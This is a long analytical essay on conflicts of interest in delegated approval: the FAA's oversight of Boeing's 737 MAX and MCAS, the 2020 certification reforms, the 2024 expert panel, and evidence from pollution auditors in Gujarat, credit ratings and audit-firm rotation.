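In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The House committee took these counts from a timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020). The international panel reported that the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the plans. The two sources may have counted at different dates or in different ways, but both report that the FAA later delegated plans it had first kept. The panel found that these included the system safety documents for MCAS. It also observed that the FAA did not seem to let other companies accept certification plans on this scale.

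Delegating more as a project goes on can be reasonable, since FAA engineers may look at an item, find it routine and move on to harder ones. That works only while the item stays as it was. When Boeing strengthened MCAS in March 2016, it did not update the certification plans that covered it or tell the office to which its unit answered. Three FAA offices had a part in the MAX's approval, but only one of them knew about the redesign before the Lion Air crash:

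| FAA office | Its job | What it knew of the stronger MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervising Boeing's ODA unit | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |
| Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group | Setting pilot training requirements | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Checking handling in flight tests | Knew, because the change affected its tests, but did not tell the other two |

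On the day Boeing approved the redesign of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the flight crew manual. The FAA's training specialists agreed, believing that MCAS was still the weaker version. Pilots who flew the MAX therefore could not learn from the manual that MCAS existed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

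In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general published a fuller audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This was possible because the process did not require anyone to give the FAA a full account of the redesigned system.

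### Concerns that stayed inside Boeing

During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS repeatedly countered a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft (adjust the stabiliser to keep the aircraft flying steadily). An authorized representative asked whether airline pilots could cope with repeated activation and what would happen if sensor readings were faulty. His colleagues, especially Boeing's test pilots, discounted his concern. Boeing decided that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The FAA did not learn of the exchange. Repeated activation caused by a faulty reading later brought down both aircraft.

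At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2017 another representative agreed that Boeing could wait until 2020 to repair a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was broken on more than 80% of the fleet. The FAA had approved it as part of the design, but nobody told the agency about the problem. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash.

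Some of this silence broke no rule, because representatives had no general duty to pass on concerns. The FAA had asked them to judge whether a design complied with FAA requirements. A representative could do that correctly without reporting something alarming that no requirement covered.

Some representatives also felt pressure, according to an internal survey. Boeing reported the results in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave them to House staff. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers kept a countdown clock for the MAX's schedule in the programme's conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called the clock an "excitement generator". He and Teal knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

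The survey measured what people felt, so it cannot show that pressure changed any approval. People who felt pressure may also have been more likely to respond. But the system relied on representatives to speak up, and more than a quarter of respondents feared the consequences of doing so. The international panel also saw signs of undue pressure, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the unit's structure did not ensure adequate independence.

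### FAA managers who overruled their specialists

Sometimes the FAA's specialists found a problem and their managers sided with Boeing. One dispute concerned the MAX's rudder cable. An engine that breaks apart can throw fragments through the aircraft, as happened in 1989 to a DC-10 that crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. FAA rules require designers to minimise this danger. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without protecting the cable better, and at least six specialists refused to endorse it. An expert panel concluded in January 2017 that the method did not provide the required minimum level of safety. The responsible manager replied that the certification had followed all the rules, and approved it anyway.

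The House committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise, including 13 technical experts and four managers. A statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee gives the number as about a dozen career engineers and managers, which is still an unusually large group to overrule.

Two other disputes involved the 787 Dreamliner. During its certification, an FAA engineer proposed a steel container for the lithium batteries, according to G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which decided against it. In January 2013, batteries caught fire or gave off smoke on two aircraft, and the FAA grounded the fleet. It then required a container. Later, Boeing removed copper foil that protected the 787's wing tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before getting approval. The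 FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on February 22, 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

Managers are entitled to overrule experts, who may be too cautious or miss the wider picture. Neither the rudder cable nor the foil played any part in the two MAX crashes. But the House committee was troubled that management never substantively rebutted the specialists' concerns about the rudder cable.

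Many FAA staff thought such decisions reflected a general attitude. In a survey that the research organisation MITRE ran for the agency from October 2019 to February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification branch said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the FAA's aviation safety staff responded, soon after two crashes, so the results probably overstate the discontent. Among the same respondents, 71% believed their immediate manager supported safety.

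### Three explanations of the failure

The evidence fits three explanations. Boeing's representatives may have been too biased or too frightened to judge properly, which would call for representatives who are more independent. The people who needed the facts about MCAS may never have received them, which would call for better channels to the regulator. Or the FAA may have favoured Boeing so much that it would have approved the aircraft anyway, which would call for a change in who runs the FAA and what they reward.

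Bias among the representatives explains the 2013 decision to play down MCAS and the postponed repair of the alert. It does not explain the questions about the single sensor and repeated activation, which an approver blinded by her employer's interests would not have asked. The representatives who asked them noticed the faults, raised them with Boeing and dropped the matter when colleagues reassured them. The result for passengers was the same whether they kept quiet out of fear or sincerely accepted the test pilots' answer, and the emails that the House staff collected do not show which it was.

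The loss of information explains more of what happened to MCAS. Some FAA offices did not learn about the redesign, one knew and did not share it, and the chief project engineer approved a system he did not understand. The House staff and the inspector general blamed poor communication, and Chao's committee conceded that communication within and between Boeing and the FAA needed improving. The international panel went furthest, concluding that FAA technical staff would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the aircraft's other flight controls if they had known its details. That judgement was made in hindsight, but the representative's questions in 2015 and 2016 show that an engineer with the right information could see the danger beforehand.

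However, some information was missing because of decisions made at Boeing. Boeing staff decided what to call MCAS when speaking to outsiders, and Boeing chose not to send the FAA the documents that recorded the ten-second test, since no rule required it. ODA also placed Boeing's managers between representatives and the agency. Better channels to the FAA would have helped only if representatives had dared to use them.

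Favouritism is the weakest explanation of why the FAA approved MCAS, because nobody has shown that FAA managers overruled a specialist on it, and the specialists who might have objected did not know enough to do so. But favouritism may help to explain why the agency delegated so much to Boeing, and it casts doubt on whether a timely warning would have been enough. The FAA's Boeing office learned about the stronger MCAS after the Lion Air crash, and the MAX kept flying for more than four months. This delay proves little alone, since an agency might reasonably wait for the facts after a single accident. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later found that during recertification Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. They also thought that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review, so his milder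 conclusions deserve some caution.

The House staff describe this as regulatory capture. They have made part of the case by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the copper foil appeal shows that Boeing sought to move a decision in its favour and succeeded. But a few disputes, chosen because they went wrong, do not establish that the FAA consistently put Boeing's interest first across its approvals. On the evidence so far, "weak capture" is a better description, since FAA engineers still rejected some of what Boeing proposed.

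The three explanations also interact. As an invented example, suppose a representative with a justified worry tells the FAA half the time, the message reaches the right specialist half the time, and managers back the specialist half the time. Only one worry in eight would then change the design, and removing any one obstacle would raise this only to one in four.

### The case for keeping delegation

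The Department of Transportation's committee defended delegation, and its best argument was that delegation takes no responsibility away from the FAA. Whether FAA staff or designees do the checking, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft complies and the FAA must find that it does. But the FAA could not fulfil this responsibility for MCAS, because its supervising engineers believed the system was a quarter as powerful as it was.

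Chao's committee also rejected the criticism that the FAA should have treated the MAX as a new aircraft. The agency certified it as an amended version of a 1967 design, so it concentrated on the parts that had changed. The committee asked a wide range of experts whether a new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a letter to the Senate, arguing that a new certificate would have required modern crew alerts. The international panel warned that a review of changes alone may overlook how a small change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. The inspector general also thought FAA guidance was inadequate for new technology in existing models. The committee looks too confident, because its experts were answering a hypothetical question and MCAS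 was the kind of small addition that a review of changes alone is likely to underrate.

Its defence of delegation itself is harder to dismiss. If the FAA had taken back all the checking, Boeing would no longer have paid the people who did it, but they would still have depended on Boeing for information about MCAS. Boeing wrote the software, ran the simulator tests and decided what to put in the documents. The FAA would also have had to replace the work of some 1,500 people who knew the aircraft well.

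The international panel recommended that the FAA take a more direct part in the safety-critical areas of delegated projects, which assumes that delegation continues. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's audit. Congress had by then passed a law changing how the FAA supervises companies like Boeing, but the audit still concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

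## How aircraft approval changed after the 737 MAX

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) became law on December 27, 2020, 21 months after the second MAX crash. It kept the ODA programme, so Boeing employees still approve Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf, but Congress tried to reduce Boeing's control over those employees and get more information to the regulator. A law passed in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, had required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's approved manual, with some exceptions. The 2020 Act removed that requirement, according to the notes to the U.S. Code on CustomsMobile.

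### Choosing and paying the representatives

Since January 1, 2022, the FAA has had to approve each person whom an aircraft designer adds to its ODA unit. It has 30 days to decide. It can withdraw an approval at any time and for any reason, and no court can review the withdrawal. Congress also barred the FAA from delegating this vetting to the company.

The change weakens Boeing's power to appoint and remove representatives but does not end it. Boeing still nominates candidates, can nominate a rejected one again, and can take a representative off the job. The FAA looks mainly at technical skill, knowledge of the rules, character and any recent enforcement record, so a well-qualified engineer who never argues with her managers would pass easily.

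The Act requires every representative to be an employee, contractor or consultant of the company, or an employee of one of its suppliers, so the source of their pay has not changed. Congress forbade the FAA to reward its own staff for meeting certification deadlines, but it set no such rule for representatives or for Boeing's managers, one of whom had received stock options for keeping the MAX on schedule.

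The FAA must also assign advisers from its safety staff to representatives at the makers of large aircraft and their engines. The advisers keep in regular contact with the representatives and monitor their work. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop a representative from talking to FAA staff, which removes the restriction that the international panel criticised in 2019. But representatives don't have to report concerns, because the duty to disclose falls on the company.

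### The ban on interference

Supervisors at manufacturers of large aircraft who interfere with a representative's work now break the law and are personally liable for a civil penalty. The Act defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to sway the representative improperly. Interference also includes assigning the representative other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

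The first definition does not cover subtler methods of interference. A manager who gives a stubborn representative a mediocre pay rise, or passes her over for an interesting project, has probably not done anything blatant. Representatives must also report interference to an office within their own company. That office investigates and reports its findings to the FAA, so the accused supervisor's employer writes the first account of what happened.

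Another section bars manufacturers and their suppliers from punishing employees who report an actual or alleged breach of FAA rules or other aviation safety law. This protects employees who think a design is illegal more clearly than those who think it is legal but dangerous. In 2016, when a representative asked about repeated MCAS activation, Boeing decided that there was no real violation of a requirement.

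### What Boeing must disclose

The strongest provision requires a company applying for a type certificate for a large aircraft to give the FAA details of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. MCAS closely fits that description, and the duty applies however dangerous the company thinks the system is. The company must also report later changes that would materially alter what it submitted, and the FAA must ensure that the flight manuals describe the system. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about the 2016 redesign of MCAS and could not have kept the system out of the manual.

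Other parts of the duty depend more on the company's own judgement. It must disclose any failure that it "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic. That does little good if its engineers have persuaded themselves that pilots will react in time. To address this, Congress barred the FAA from delegating findings about any feature whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous until FAA staff have validated the feature's underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA can then delegate the findings, and routine tasks are exempt from the restriction.

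A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Boeing had at least $200 million at stake in its contract with Southwest. A company weighing only the fine against such a contract would keep quiet, although a grounding or the loss of the FAA's trust would be far more damaging.

| Provision | Tie it weakens | What Boeing keeps |
|---|---|---|
| FAA approval of each new representative | Appointment and removal | Nominating, employing and reassigning them |
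| Advisers and free contact with the FAA | Control of information | Day-to-day supervision |
| Ban on interference | Career and ownership; checking one's own work, where duties conflict | Pay, promotion and ranking |
| Duty to disclose | Control of information | The first estimate of how bad a failure would be |
| Limit on delegating critical features | Control of information | The finding itself, once the FAA has checked the assumptions |

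The Act also addressed favouritism inside the FAA. FAA supervisors may not oversee a company that employed them in the previous year. For two years, a company may not have a former FAA inspector represent it before the agency if that person used to inspect the company. Appeals like the one over the 787's copper foil now end in a written decision with reasons, and FAA employees as well as manufacturers can appeal. Officials who discuss an appeal privately with the company must disclose the conversation.

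### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the US, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair and closed it without putting back the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal.

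The accident is a poor test of the 2020 Act, because most of the Act concerns how companies and the FAA approve designs, and here the design was sound but the factory had built the aircraft wrongly. It is better evidence about the value of an independent signature. Since November 2019, the FAA's own inspectors, whom Boeing does not pay, had signed the airworthiness certificate of every new MAX, including this one. The certificate confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. But an inspector at the end of the line could not see that bolts were missing behind a cabin wall, and had no paperwork that would have prompted a check.

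The FAA reacted by limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, according to a background note in the Centre for Aviation's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025). Because Boeing is paid per aircraft, the cap is probably a much heavier penalty than any fine listed in the Act.

### What the expert panel found

A review of Boeing's safety culture was already under way. The Act had required the FAA to convene an expert panel within 30 days, but the panel first met in March 2023, about two years late. Its 24 members were independent experts and people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other companies with ODA units. A recommendation needed the support of at least 18 members to go into the report. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. Boeing's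 lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees beforehand.

The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024, seven weeks after the blowout. It credited Boeing with separating the management of its ODA unit from its design engineers and business units in 2021, and with appointing an ombudsperson to advise representatives in 2022. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first.

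Some representatives told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or they received new assignments they had not asked for. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing audited each engineer's performance for the FAA every year. The engineer's company supervisor, who also had authority over her pay and career, took part in the audit and could mark down decisions that had inconvenienced him.

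Employees had a confidential reporting system called Speak Up, but many doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers did not consistently pass these reports into Boeing's safety system. The panel also warned that, under Boeing's arrangements, a manager could investigate a report from within his own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to raise concerns.

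The panel gave examples of retaliation but did not estimate how common it was, and some employees may have mistaken ordinary reassignments for retaliation. The panel also could not measure whether Boeing's reforms had worked, because Boeing produced no figures on their effects when asked. Still, the findings concern pay and career ties, which the Act had largely left alone, and they came three years after it passed.

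Some of the trouble came from the FAA. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a representative and the FAA team supervising the unit, without consulting either. The disputes over the rudder cable and the copper foil were similar, and a representative who has seen this happen has less reason to object. The panel also criticised the FAA for asking representatives to report on Boeing matters outside their delegated work. Colleagues who suspect a representative of informing on them may tell her less.

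The panel gave Boeing six months to prepare a plan. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, cut this to 90 days, according to a senator's statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The senator also said that interference was still occurring. By September 2024 the FAA had accepted all 53 recommendations, as it announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

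### Who signs for each finished jet

Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit used to issue airworthiness certificates for the FAA. The FAA took this task back for the MAX on November 26, 2019, and for the 787 on February 15, 2022, after a series of production defects. Boeing's representatives continued to approve other work under the ODA.

In August 2023 FAA officials tried to return the task to Boeing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that they had used no objective criteria, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing. Problems found in 737 inspections had been rising at the time, and the case for returning the 787 work rested on three inspections. The door-plug accident halted the plan.

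The next attempt was more gradual. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 1, 2025. From September 29 of that year, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. FAA (2025) justified this arrangement by a review of Boeing's production quality. On July 20, 2026, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all new aircraft of both types, and it still does so as of October 2026. The FAA does not let Boeing approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by itself.

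FAA (2026) gave two reasons for the change. First, over eight months the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. Second, the change frees inspectors to look for problems earlier in manufacturing. This second reason is persuasive, since an inspector on the assembly line had a better chance of catching the open door plug than one who arrived at the end.

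The first reason is weaker. Comparing alternate weeks is a far better test than three inspections, because the same factory built the aircraft in both sets and a lax signer should have found fewer faults. But the FAA gave no figures in its announcement, and Boeing's signers knew that the agency was comparing them with its own staff. A trial is also a poor test for rare faults. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one aircraft in 1,000 reaches the end of the line with a fault as serious as the missing bolts, and that the trial covered 360 aircraft. There would be a 70% chance that no such aircraft appeared in either set, in which case the results would look comparable however carefully each side checked.

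Pressure is also likely to be greatest at the final certificate. Airlines pay much of the price on delivery, so a representative who refuses to sign delays her own employer's income. The FAA says it will keep auditing production and observing the company's safety culture, which gives it a chance to notice if refusals become suspiciously rare.

View from the Wing defends the decision by saying that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing at least 40,000. That is a good argument for delegating design work, where few people know the aircraft well, but it is less relevant to final inspections, which FAA staff had carried out on every new MAX for almost six years.

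### Separate checkers in Europe

In Europe, by contrast, company staff who check designs act for the manufacturer and not the regulator, so they do not have to serve both. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the manufacturer as a design organisation, and the manufacturer then declares in its own name that a design meets the rules. EASA decides how much to verify itself based on how new, complex and critical an item is and how well the company has performed before.

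Under the EU's certification rules, known as Part 21, someone who did not produce the evidence that a design complies must verify and sign it. The company must also monitor whether its own system is working. Under the first rule, an engineer who chose a single sensor for a flight-control system could not also confirm that a single sensor was acceptable.

The separation is limited, because EASA's guidance lets the checker work alongside the engineers who prepare the evidence, and the same company pays them all. A second reviewer under the same management catches honest mistakes but does little against pressure from senior managers. Boeing's experience is another reason for caution. Its reorganisation put representatives under separate supervisors on paper, but some kept reporting to their old ones.

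In Europe, the manufacturer signs a statement that the finished aircraft conforms to the approved design, and a national aviation authority issues the airworthiness certificate, usually on the strength of that statement. The government's certificate still relies on the company's knowledge, but the two documents at least show who vouched for what. That is harder to tell under ODA, where a Boeing employee signs on the FAA's behalf.

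The MAX case does not show which system is safer, because EASA also accepted the aircraft in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work. European passengers therefore flew on it with the same version of MCAS.

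## What happens when someone else picks or pays the approver

The rules that followed Enron and the 737 MAX left the approved company paying its approver. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, ran an experiment in which the audited companies neither picked nor paid their pollution auditors. It is the best evidence on the effects of such an arrangement. The evidence on accountants and credit-rating agencies is weaker because nobody randomly assigned changes in who picked or paid them, so researchers have had to compare companies that also differed in other ways.

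### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the state's Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, an audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

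Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

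The trial covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for these audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the two agree, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
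| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings match the re-checks |

The colleges were licensed to audit only a dirtier class of plant, so they had no stake in this market. Near the end of the second year, they also repeated readings at some plants in the old system without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were in the two groups.

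Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found 59% of plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all the pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings were legal, and auditors wrongly reported another 29% as legal.

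The new system cut that 29% to roughly 5%. Particle readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have, so some auditors were still dishonest.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms. A firm that measures one factory truthfully and invents figures for another in the same season is going easy out of calculation, not unconscious bias. But bias may still matter more in accounting, because the value of a company's goodwill leaves much more room for interpretation than a pollution reading.

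Factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those extreme readings were genuine, because the plants had records of breaking the rules.

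The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. More accurate reports led only the dirtiest factories to clean up, which makes sense because the board was likely to act only on very high readings. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

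### What the trial can and cannot credit

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They expected the changes to depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone re-checks the work. If nobody re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and report as before.

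Under the earlier formula, silence pays when p < qV/L, which shows why the parts might fit together. Random assignment shrinks qV by largely removing the future business that a plant can take away, and re-checks raise p, the chance of exposure. The bonus works like the supervisor's reward in Tirole's model.

Only the bonus has separate evidence, because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This is consistent with auditors reporting more truthfully once they were paid for accuracy, but the comparison is over time, not randomised. The evidence for re-checks is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at old-system plants if a college had recently re-checked another of their clients, perhaps because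 they now thought any plant could be re-checked.

The trial does not isolate the effect of random assignment, the part that most resembles proposals for financial auditors. It also does not show that higher pay alone would have helped. If extra income alone improved a firm's work, it should have done so for all its clients, yet the same firms reported differently under the two systems.

Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade, for instance if the colleges began colluding with auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner water and air were worth about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also doubt that yearly reassignment would suit financial audits, because a new firm has to learn the client's books, and suggest longer terms.

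### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged the investors who read their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P followed in 1974, so for four years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses that gap to compare the ratings that both agencies gave to the same bonds.

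While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds likely to bring S&P higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, where Jiang and colleagues expected a stronger conflict of interest. A general improvement in bond safety would not explain why S&P's ratings caught up, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

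Higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a different reading of the same episode, in which issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. The paper reports that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits, and that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting default than those paid by investors.

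Both accounts could be right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that private information lets an agency correct eight ratings in every hundred, while the wish to please big clients leads it to inflate three. Its ratings improve on average, but investors who buy the three bonds with inflated ratings are still misled. Researchers would miss the inflation if they tested only average accuracy, and the improvement if they tested only average leniency.

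The link to fees is harder to explain by information alone. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings from one paid by investors. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The historical evidence suggests that who pays an approver affects how lenient it is, but does not show that investors would be better informed if they went back to paying for ratings.

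### Consulting fees and the quality of audits

When the SEC made companies disclose what they paid their auditors, researchers could test whether consulting work compromises an audit. Using disclosures from the first half of 2001, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of a company's accounting estimates that a statistical model cannot explain and that researchers take as a sign of managers manipulating profits. Disclosing high consulting fees had a small negative effect on share prices.

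In the same year, *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between auditors' warnings that a client might not survive another year and the client's consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, which covered only manufacturers in financial difficulty, also found no link between these warnings and consulting fees. It did find that warnings were more common where audit fees were higher, perhaps because a company in trouble takes more work to audit.

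These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Letting a healthy client nudge its profit up to a forecast is a small favour that seldom comes to light, while failing to warn about a client that then collapses is much more likely to end in court. An auditor might do the first but never the second, so both results could be correct.

Discretionary accruals are also difficult to measure. Ashbaugh and colleagues (2003) repeated the analysis of Frankel, Johnson and Nelson but adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, and the results changed. Ashbaugh and colleagues found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts either, and no systematic evidence that auditors who sold more consulting had compromised their independence.

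An invented example shows how such an adjustment can matter. Suppose accruals average 6% of assets at very profitable companies and 2% at the rest, regardless of auditor. If 60% of heavy buyers of consulting are very profitable, accruals in that group average 4.4%. If only 30% of other companies are very profitable, their accruals average 3.2%. A researcher who ignored profitability would find a gap of 1.2 percentage points and could blame the auditors for it, although none had done anything wrong.

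The studies that found no harm may have missed it. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that the usual measures are too crude to detect harm, or that the harm is confined to a small group of companies. Suppose auditors issue warnings about 10% of troubled companies, and consulting fees halve that rate at one in twenty of the companies that buy a lot of consulting from their auditors. The rate among all the heavy buyers would fall only to 9.75%. A researcher would need more than 200,000 troubled companies in each group, heavy buyers and others, to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Reynolds and Francis found 2,439 among the US companies they studied for 1996.

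So this literature isn't enough to justify the Sarbanes–Oxley bans on consulting, but it doesn't refute them either. The better argument for the bans is that they keep auditors from checking their own work.

### Compulsory changes of audit firm

For decades, Italy has limited how long a company may keep the same auditor. A company appoints a firm for three years and may renew the appointment twice, so the firm must leave after nine years. The auditor can hope for reappointment in the first two terms but not in the last. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, took more cautious accounting as the sign of a good audit and expected audits to be best in the final term. The results confirmed this, according to Bocconi University, where two of the three worked.

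Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) reached a less favourable conclusion from Italian data in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, because audited profits were of lower quality in a new audit firm's first three years than later. Changing firms was also expensive. New auditors charged 16% less than usual in the first year while working 17% more hours, then more than recovered the discount through higher fees. This resembles the low-balling that DeAngelo described, and it persisted even though the law limited how many years a firm had to recoup its loss.

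The two findings are more alike than the conclusions drawn from them, since both show a new firm doing worse at first. An auditor who is still learning the business would produce weak audits early and better ones later, and so would one who is still hoping for reappointment. A further improvement between the second and third terms is more consistent with the hope of reappointment, because six years is a long time to spend learning one company's books. But any rule that creates more final terms also creates more first ones. A nine-year limit puts a third of all audits in a firm's first three years, compared with 15% if companies kept their auditors for 20.

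In 2014 the European Union adopted a rule requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms, normally after ten years. Member states may allow longer if the company puts the audit out to tender. The EU already required audit partners to rotate, and the US kept only that requirement. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, explains why it is hard to say in advance which approach is better. Rotating both firms and partners may bring in a fresh view more often and make departing auditors more critical, but it also gives auditors less reason to invest in understanding a client.

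Limits on how long a firm may audit a client can also leave a partner with very little time. A partner who takes over in her firm's eighth year with an Italian client has at most two years left, even if the rules for partners would let her stay longer. She has little future income from the client to protect, so she should be stricter, but she also has little reason to learn its business. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2025) examines this trade-off in Italy.

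Reviews of the evidence have not found clear support for firm rotation. Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015), in *The audit mandatory rotation rule*, concluded that research had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs. ICAS, the Scottish accountants' professional body, found the evidence inconclusive. Rotation might make auditors appear more independent, but most studies did not find that it made them more independent in fact. ICAS represents people whom the rule inconveniences, and an institute of EY, one of the four largest audit firms, published the 2015 review, though neither fact makes the conclusions wrong. The 2015 review also came too early to include results from the EU reform, which took effect in 2016.

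### When the regulator chooses the auditor

With rotation, the company still chooses its next auditor. South Korea went further in 2019. After a company has picked its own auditor for six years, the regulator picks one for the next three, although the company still pays. This gives researchers a rare chance to study the power to hire and fire auditors. In *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) study Korea's use of designated auditors and note that there had been little research on that power outside the laboratory.

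The newest results favour the Korean system. Kim and Kim found that having the regulator appoint auditors was associated with better financial reporting, measured mainly by how much companies smoothed their profits from year to year. The strength of the association varied with the type of auditor.

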